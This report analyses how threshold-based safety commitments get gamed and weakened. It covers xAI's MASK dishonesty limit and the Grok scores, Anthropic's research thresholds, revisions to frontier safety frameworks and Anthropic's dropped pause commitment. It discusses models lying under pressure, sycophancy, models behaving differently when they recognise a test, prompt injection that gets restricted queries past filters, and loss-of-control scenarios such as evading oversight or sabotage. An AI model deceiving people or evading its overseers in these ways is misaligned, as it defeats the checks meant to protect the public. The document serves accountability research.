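By convention, scientists treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as a pass and call the result "significant". The *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. Journals prefer significant results, so a researcher who has tried several analyses is tempted to report the one that passes.

*Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (Brodeur et al., 2016) examined about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few *p*-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. Journals rejecting weak results would explain some of the missing values, but not the surplus just below 0.05. The paper estimates that 10–20% of the tests that narrowly passed did so because researchers had chosen a specification that made the result significant. These were mostly small choices about which data and controls to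 include, and each may have been defensible on its own.

Medical researchers have tried to limit this freedom by requiring scientists to register a trial and name its main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration became mandatory, 2 (8%) did. Industry sponsorship and the use of placebos did not explain the change.

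This is a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials, and other things besides registration changed around 2000. For example, standard treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, some researchers might have presented that measure as the main one.

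The details of registration also matter. In 2024, Brodeur and co-authors published a study of 15,992 tests from randomised trials in economics. Registered trials showed about as much sign of selective analysis as unregistered ones, but trials for which researchers had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

### What made gaming worse or better

Who produced the result had the clearest influence on its accuracy. New York eliminated score inflation by having teachers with no connection to the pupils or schools grade the exams, which remained just as important to both. Independence from the tested party was also central to the Gujarat reforms, but auditors there got better pay and faced rechecks at the same time. Outside auditors are clearly not enough by themselves, since Gujarat had them from the start and they depended on the plants for business.

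Rechecks do not have to be frequent. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of a recheck was part of a package that prevented most false reports. Tentative evidence also suggests that, at plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after an unexpected recheck there, even though the recheck did not affect their pay. But it helps if the recheck differs from the original test in a way the tested party cannot prepare for, because repeating the official emissions test on a Volkswagen would have produced another pass.

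Harsh consequences had mixed effects. They came with shorter waits in England and more cheating in Chicago, while New York's teachers inflated scores for reasons that had little to do with official rewards. One plausible explanation is that honest improvement was easier in some cases than in others. English managers could use rising budgets to schedule more operations, but a Chicago teacher whose pupils were years behind could do little to help them catch up by May and could easily change their answers. If this is right, pressure on AI developers is more likely to produce real safety work when they know how to fix the problem and have time to do it.

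Teachers and researchers could both game a threshold more easily because they were free to make decisions after seeing the result. The New York teachers knew which exam papers had narrowly failed, and the economists knew which analyses had reached significance. Both groups could get a result over the threshold by making small judgements that did not feel like fraud.

The Gujarat audits are also evidence against the idea that developers will hide bad results mainly by not reporting them. False readings there were about as common as missing reports, because auditors had little reason to expect anyone to check. False results are likely to be rare only where someone can prove them false.

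### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The biggest difference is that people understood the dangers in most of these cases much better than anyone understands the dangers of AI models. Inspectors knew that suspended particles damage the lungs and that a reading of 200 milligrams was worse than one of 150, so repeating the measurement checked the hazard itself. If an independent laboratory confirms a model's score on a biology benchmark, it shows that the developer reported the score correctly, but not that a model with that score would be useless to someone building a weapon. Gujarat's reforms would help catch misreported scores but would not help establish whether a passing score means a model is safe. They could even do harm if an independent pass made people more confident than the benchmark justified.

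Careless testing can also be harder to detect in AI than in pollution audits. An auditor in Gujarat who did no work had to invent a reading, which an engineer could later contradict. A tester who makes little effort to draw out an AI model's dangerous abilities gets a low score without inventing anything, and a recheck that uses the same weak methods will produce a similar score. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, which left evidence for investigators to find, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test even if nobody programmed it to.

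Statistical detection is much harder with so few AI developers and major releases. Jacob and Levitt had data on more than 35,000 classrooms. Suppose that 19% of honest results fall just inside a limit, as the engineers' readings for suspended particles did under the old system. If ten AI models each had one honest result, four or more would fall there by chance about 10% of the time, so even twice the expected rate would be weak evidence of gaming. Leading AI developers get far more public attention than a textile plant in Surat, which may partly make up for the small numbers, at least where outsiders can run the test.

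The plants, schools, hospitals and carmakers also had to meet limits set by others. A plant owner who exceeded the limit on suspended particles could not raise it, and so had to clean up, cheat or risk punishment. An AI developer has an easier way to avoid failing, because it can rewrite its own safety framework. Evidence from these industries may therefore overstate how often AI developers will falsify results.

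## When developers set numeric limits, how demanding are they?

xAI is a good example of how a developer sets a limit for itself. From August 2025 to June 2026, its safety framework made a score on a public benchmark a condition of release. Its main model already met the limit on the day xAI published it. Six days later, xAI reported that a new model had missed it by more than 20 percentage points, and released the model anyway.

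### How MASK measures dishonesty

The benchmark, MASK, has 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. For example, a model might have to speak for a company that the truth would embarrass. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. Record the model's answer in a situation where lying would be to its advantage.
2. Ask about the same matter in a separate setting, to find out what the model believes.
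3. Compare the two answers.

MASK's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. MASK separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that repeats its own false belief isn't lying. Dodging the question doesn't count as a lie either. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 400, its rate is 40%, although it lied on half of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

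### Where the limit came from

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework whose thresholds were placeholders such as "X%", each with an example. For MASK, an honesty benchmark, the example was a dishonesty rate below 50%. xAI promised an updated version within three months but published it on 20 August, about three months late. The update adopted the example as the limit, a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 (xAI, 2025).

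Some of the draft's other examples were much more demanding. On a test of practical virology, the example limit was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models scored 35.4%. Grok 4 later scored 60% on the test's text-only questions, and it exceeded all six of the draft's example limits for biology and cybersecurity. xAI left all six out of the August framework. It also dropped four example limits on a model's values, such as how far it favours gaining power, and a sentence saying safeguards were adequate "only if" scores were within the thresholds.

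This comparison may be unfair to xAI because the company measured Grok 4's biology and cybersecurity scores with safeguards removed, while the draft's limits may have been meant for a model that could refuse to answer. Still, xAI adopted only one of the example limits, and Grok 4 met it with a rate of 43%.

The 50% figure was in the draft months before Grok 4 came out, so xAI did not invent it to fit that model's score. But xAI could have chosen a stricter limit in August and did not. The limit also could not have delayed Grok 4, whose release Nolan (2025) had described more than a month earlier in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

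In December 2025, xAI kept its MASK limit and its limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries unchanged. It also repeated its August statement that it planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks. Instead, xAI removed both numeric limits in its June 2026 framework, which refers to "risk tiers" for each type of risk without saying what they are.

### What the Grok models scored

The table compares the rates in seven Grok system cards with the limit in force at the time. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering.

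| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | Under 50% | Yes |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Under 50% | No |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | Under 50% | Yes |
| | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | Under 50% | No |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | Under 50% | Yes |
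| | Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 46% | Under 50% | Yes |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified MASK | Under 50% | Yes, if the modified test counts |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, on "MASK-Rectified" | None | – |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, on "MASK-Rectified" | None | – |

xAI did not mention the limit when it reported the first failure. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Yet the same card acknowledges that the model can serve as a general-purpose chatbot, which was xAI's reason for running the test at all.

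The second failure shows how much the score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without reasoning. xAI left this instruction out of its deployed prompt and recommended that outside developers add their own, although it wrote elsewhere in the card that it had adopted such an instruction. Grok 4's 43%, by contrast, was measured with an honesty instruction in the prompt. To check either score, an outsider would need to know which prompt xAI had used.

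xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model to be honest, but its dishonesty rates of 49% and 46% were both higher than Grok 4's. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken answer, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The rise in sycophancy, for which xAI had set no limit, would be expected if the company had concentrated on dishonesty, which had one, but many other things also changed between the two models.

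### Did the rates creep up to the limit?

The reasoning versions of Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 scored 43%, 47% and 49%. These scores are weak evidence of a steady rise toward 50%, because three unrelated numbers would be in rising order one time in six. Including Grok Code Fast 1, which is also a reasoning model, makes the sequence 43%, 72%, 47%, 49%, with no clear trend. The change in prompts between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast could also account for some of the rise.

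All four passing scores on the original test were within seven points of the limit. This could be bunching, or similar models trained by one company may tend to get similar scores. xAI also published two clear failures, which is hard to reconcile with a company rerunning every test until it passed. There are too few results to tell which explanation is right.

Grok 4.1's 49% is also too close to the limit to be a secure pass. If its true rate is 49%, it would fail about one in four new tests of 1,000 similar questions.

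The scores fell steeply from April 2026, but xAI had changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the changes. The card compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as on the original test, so xAI may not have rerun Grok 4 on the modified version.

xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduces "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, since an actor reading a script is not lying. But SpaceXAI did not also publish a score under the old grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from the new rules. It also described the result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". The rate nearly tripled to 1.90% in SpaceXAI's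 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), but this broke no limit because none was set. The company had corrected its MASK result five days after first publishing the card.

xAI may have dropped the limit while rewriting its policy to fit the European Union's code of practice, since the new framework borrows much of the code's vocabulary. The timing does not suggest that the company was avoiding an imminent failure, because its last published rate before the June framework was 27%.

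### The limit on restricted queries

xAI's other limit covers restricted biology and chemistry questions. The closest figures it published are the shares of those questions that its safeguards failed to block.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast | No figure | No figure | Under 5% |
| Grok 4.1, direct questions | 3% | 0% | Under 5% |
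| Grok 4.1, with prompt injection | 20% | 12% | Under 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | No figure | No figure | Under 5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.1% | 3.3% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | None |

Prompt injection means adding text designed to get a request past the safeguards. xAI's framework did not specify whether the limit applied to such attacks. If it did, Grok 4.1's filter let through four times the permitted share of biology questions. The model might still have refused some of those questions, so the share it answered could be lower. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that the filter stopped "almost all" direct requests.

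xAI gave a MASK score in all five cards from the period when the limits applied, including two failing scores, but gave figures close to the restricted-query limit in only one. This fits the theory that developers are more likely to leave out results that readers cannot check, but one company and five cards are weak evidence.

An error in another of xAI's private tests shows the problem with relying on the developer. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Three months later, it disclosed that the results in its earlier model cards came from the English requests alone. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. Outsiders could hardly have found the mistake because they did not have the requests.

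### Is a weak number better than none?

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the 50% limit "comically bad". The limit is lax, since it lets a model lie on almost half the questions.

Even with a tougher limit, MASK would have little to do with catastrophe. xAI used it to assess the risk of losing control of an AI, but MASK does not test for any of the ways this could happen, such as an AI evading oversight or copying itself to other computers. A model could answer all 1,000 questions truthfully and still sabotage its developer's code when given the tools to do so. A model could also fail because it readily plays a dishonest press officer, yet be no threat to anyone. The critic also questioned xAI's excuse for Grok Code Fast 1, because a model that writes and runs code is a strange one to exempt if the worry is loss of control.

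The best defence of the limit is that outsiders could check it, as the critic did. In August 2026, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the current framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the published framework gives no numbers for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test for which xAI's first draft had suggested a limit of 15%, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that score was close to the current threshold.

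I find this defence partly persuasive, but being caught did not change what xAI released. The August and December frameworks also allowed xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could have cited this clause for Grok Code Fast 1 but did not.

### Anthropic's numbers for AI research

Anthropic set numeric thresholds that were much harder to reach, but reaching them did not block a release. It wanted to rule out that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. No benchmark measures that directly, so Anthropic relied on an inability argument. It gave its models smaller research tasks and estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given result.

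The table gives two examples from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In both, the model has to make a program run faster.

| Task | Reference level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise low-level code for AI chips | 300 times faster, about 40 hours of expert work | 252 times | 427 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster, about 4–8 hours of expert work | 16.5 times | 34 times |

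Opus 4.6 achieved the 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of supporting tools. It achieved less than half that with Anthropic's standard tools, so a test using only those would have made it appear well below the 300-fold level.

Anthropic had set benchmark levels below which it could readily rule out a model's ability to replace a junior researcher. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels, and that benchmarks alone could no longer settle the question. It wrote that Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to be informative, and that the company would probably stop using them. Anthropic still judged that neither model could replace a junior researcher, relying in each case largely on a survey of its own staff.

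That judgement may well have been right, since speeding up a program with a clear measure of success is much easier than months of open-ended research. But once models passed the numeric limits, Anthropic had no harder numeric test ready, and the decision came to depend on the opinions of its own staff.

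## How has the wording of safety commitments changed?

Developers make most of their safety commitments in words rather than numbers. They can loosen these commitments by changing "will" to "may" or dropping an item from a list, and such changes are harder to notice than a deleted number because few readers compare two versions line by line. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this comparison for seven developers' safety frameworks. Zhu found that about three-quarters of significant changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

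### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, which made 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced 12 in full. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one, then searched the newer one for additions. This produced a list of 710 commitments, counting any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may".

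Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then recorded whether the developer had strengthened the commitment, weakened it, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

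Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change and its direction. Three real changes show how this worked:

- **Announced.** Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog gave both phrases.
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog it wrote of "adjusting" the schedule, without indicating which way.
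- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. It replaced this with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, which none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned.

### What Zhu found

The table gives the number of material changes in each revision. The last column gives the share of those changes that the developer announced only partially or not at all.

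| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
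| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, or 75% of the existing commitments they materially changed. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out, so no single company accounts for the result. Leaving out the 54 changes that went in both directions lowers the share to 70%.

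The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the weakened share to 48%, but that would be too generous, because a new commitment may be vague or may replace a better one. Still, it would be wrong to say that developers weakened 75% of their commitments, since they added many new ones while loosening old ones. The count also gives every change equal weight, so making a meeting less frequent counts as much as dropping a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

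Developers published some account of the changes for eight revisions, but did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes in them (64%). They did not mention 118 of the 392 (30%) even in general terms, which is Zhu's lenient measure. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, and counting all its changes as unidentified would raise the 64% to 71%.

Developers failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which only requires them to mention the general subject of a change, the figures were 33% and 30%. The main difference was that developers were less likely to make the direction of a change clear when it weakened a commitment. Microsoft's word "adjusting", which doesn't indicate a direction, is typical. Developers fully identified a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though several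 of those comparisons involve only two to four strengthenings.

Developers made some changes without issuing a new version number. They replaced nine files under the same label or web address, mostly to fix typos or links. But in one of these replacements, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework from models that "match or exceed" the most capable ones to models that exceed them.

Anthropic has done more than other developers to make its changes visible. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions, but not for its largest, the 2026 revision that removed its commitment to pause. Zhu checked one of the marked-up copies and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Zhu argues that regulators should require a list of every material change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also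 preserves the old text of safety goals that the company has completed or changed.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did all the repeat coding. Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, makes Claude.

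Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement with Zhu was 0.92 on how a commitment had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. In this sample, the models put the weakened share at 77% and 78%, compared with Zhu's 85%.

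The lenient measure is the least reliable of the main results because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases. The strict measure fell only from 67% to 64%, and the weakened share from 77% to 75%. Zhu released the documents and the coding so others can repeat the work.

### One threshold, word by word

A few changes in wording substantially altered Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, with version 3.0, from September 2025.

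| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | A model that could speed up research no longer meets the definition until someone has used it that way |
| "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "substantially accelerating" | The example of a doubling is gone |
| "from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | The starting point for the comparison is no longer fixed |

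Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2 units in 2026. Under the old wording, progress in 2026 is double the 2020–2024 rate, which matches the 2x example. Under the new wording, DeepMind could compare 2026 with 2025, find an increase of a third, and decide that this is not substantial. The 2x was only an example, so the movable starting point and the removal of the word "can" may matter more.

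There is a reasonable case for the wording "has been used" in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It allows the company to judge the threshold by its own pace of research, so a weak test cannot hide a real acceleration. The framework also provides for early-warning tests before a model reaches the threshold. But outsiders cannot see how fast DeepMind's research is moving, so they would have to rely on the company to tell them whether the threshold has been reached.

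Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu counted this as a partial announcement because readers would learn that the definitions had changed, but not that this one had become less precise.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar changes elsewhere in version 3.0. DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through new attacks and revised threat models, but now writes that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". DeepMind also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one less specific definition and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

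### DeepMind's next revision

Seven months later, Google DeepMind mostly tightened its commitments. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which require assessment and safeguards for some risks before a model reaches the main thresholds. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the company also raised its security standard for models that could be seriously misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups.

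Under version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, a model past a threshold posed an acceptable risk "if, for example", certain conditions held, which left room for reasons that DeepMind had not listed. DeepMind improved the wording in version 3.1 by removing "for example". The conditions are still flexible, since DeepMind can meet the security condition by judging its existing security "adequate".

The same revision loosened other passages. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if DeepMind also believes that the improvement could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

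DeepMind also gave itself more freedom over its "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model is nearing a dangerous level. If a model set off an alert while still far from that level, version 3.0 suggested extra testing. Version 3.1 suggests that DeepMind may update the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was badly set, but it lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result.

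By Zhu's strict measure, DeepMind fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings in this revision and none of the six weakenings.

### How strong were the commitments to begin with?

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the best developer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have raised their scores a great deal just by copying one another.

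Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". No developer scored above 50% for having a clear policy to halt development if safeguards fall short. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numeric capability thresholds. None scored above 10% for numeric limits on safeguards, which seems harsh on xAI, since it set a numeric limit on restricted questions.

These scores measure what a developer wrote down, so a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model can still earn credit. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Even so, the low scores indicate that few commitments were strict to begin with, so most of the weakening Zhu found was probably in promises that were already fairly loose.

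### Clauses about competitors

Some developers have made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found explicit or implied clauses of this kind in six frameworks as of October 2025.

| Developer | How rivals enter the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
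| Google DeepMind | No clause in 2024. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but may still use weaker security if similar public models have it. |
| OpenAI | No clause in 2023. From April 2025, it may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. |
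| Meta | From February 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if the feared scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft and Amazon | From February 2025, they considered how much a model adds to what existing tools can do, which could include rivals' models. |

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards use the careful developer's time and money but achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's version has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

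Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can make these judgements well. A developer would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, yet in May 2025 Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Even an accurate comparison would not show that relaxing safeguards is harmless. Terrorists may not know about the riskier model or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may help them more than either alone. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. Loss of control is worse still, because each uncontrolled model is another chance of disaster. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2%.

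Small relaxations can also add up. If companies regard a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, ten such increases in a row raise total risk by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival does not prevent this, because the least careful company sets the level the others have to beat.

Under Meta's wording, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be "critical" on its own, because the threat scenario could still occur with the other.

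These clauses make a threshold less strict even if no developer uses them. An outsider who knows that a model crossed the threshold can no longer tell what the developer must do, because that also depends on the developer's private assessment of another company.

### Why did the wording weaken?

If strict thresholds cause developers to soften their promises, commitments about thresholds should have weakened more than others. Zhu's published results do not show whether this happened, because they count 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds and 60 to the consequences of a result but do not give the share of each that weakened. Zhu does report that developers repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds, including DeepMind's doubling and xAI's limits. Naver also dropped a rule that called for early testing whenever a model's performance had increased sixfold. This fits the theory, but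 governance commitments, which few people would call strict, had more material changes than any other kind.

Developers were also relatively open about changing thresholds. They failed to mention 18% of these changes even in general terms, the lowest share for any of Zhu's nine categories. For governance changes, the share was 36%. The differences between categories could be due to chance, or they could mean that developers know readers will notice when a clear threshold moves.

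Getting close to a threshold may explain some changes, but it does not seem to be the main cause. Anthropic wrote that it was revising its policy in 2026 before its models reached the higher levels, while xAI dropped draft limits that Grok 4 had already exceeded. If closeness were the main cause, the companies with the most capable models should have weakened their commitments much more than the others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments they changed. Microsoft and Naver, which Stelling and colleagues do not count among the leading developers, did so for 71% (20 of 28). The share also did not rise as models improved, and was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% in those since. A commitment can be a burden long before a model is dangerous. For example, Naver's original framework called for tests every three months.

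The evidence for competition is more direct, because it is in the frameworks themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added or broadened a clause about rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. But competition doesn't explain many of the other changes well. For example, DeepMind gained no obvious advantage over OpenAI by leaving out the names of its councils. Legal caution may better explain edits like that, especially now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

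Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have learned that their first wording was wrong. The early frameworks were untried, and some of their rules were probably impractical. If the first drafts were too ambitious, honest corrections could weaken commitments more often than they strengthen them. DeepMind's revisions, which included both weakenings and strengthenings, look partly like learning. But a company with a good reason to relax a promise also has good reason to explain the change, and developers fully identified only 30% of their weakenings. Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the details. That could explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings are harder to spot than strengthenings.

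Competition and the burden of keeping promises therefore probably explain part of the weakening, and learning another part. There is much less evidence that strictness itself was a cause. Researchers could test this better by rating how strict each commitment was and how close the developer's models were to triggering it, then checking whether the strict commitments that were close to being triggered weakened most. Zhu's public data would be a good starting point.

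## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the old policy had put heavy pressure on the company's judgements about risk. His account is unusually direct evidence of how thresholds affect the people who apply them, because insiders rarely describe this pressure in public. In its official explanation, Anthropic gave more weight to competition.

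### What the old policy required

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level for more dangerous models. Its central promise, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to put the required safeguards in place.

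Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four main thresholds. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI R&D" for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
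| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards against misuse and theft, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals were acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, which would stop states from stealing the weights, and probably a similar written case |

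If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it. It had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place or find temporary measures that protected equally well, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw a model it could not protect from misuse, and delete the weights of a model it could not protect from theft. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

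Anthropic could have avoided pausing by invoking the clause about less careful rivals, which it had broadened in 2024. Using the clause would have required the company to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. The commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, but avoiding a pause would have required an embarrassing public statement.

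### Two earlier revisions

Anthropic had already loosened some rules that it found hard to follow. According to a review of the policy's first year in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised. The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had made teams test often when they should have been improving the tests. This is a plausible example of a strict rule making safety work worse, but the only account comes from the company that missed the deadline.

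The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from the employees best placed to steal them. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

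Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It reasoned that the feared weapons scenarios involved many people using an unguarded model, and that a "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this possible. The danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by the model itself, which did not require theft either. Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, as the theory predicts when a burdensome threshold gets close. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered these insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

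### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

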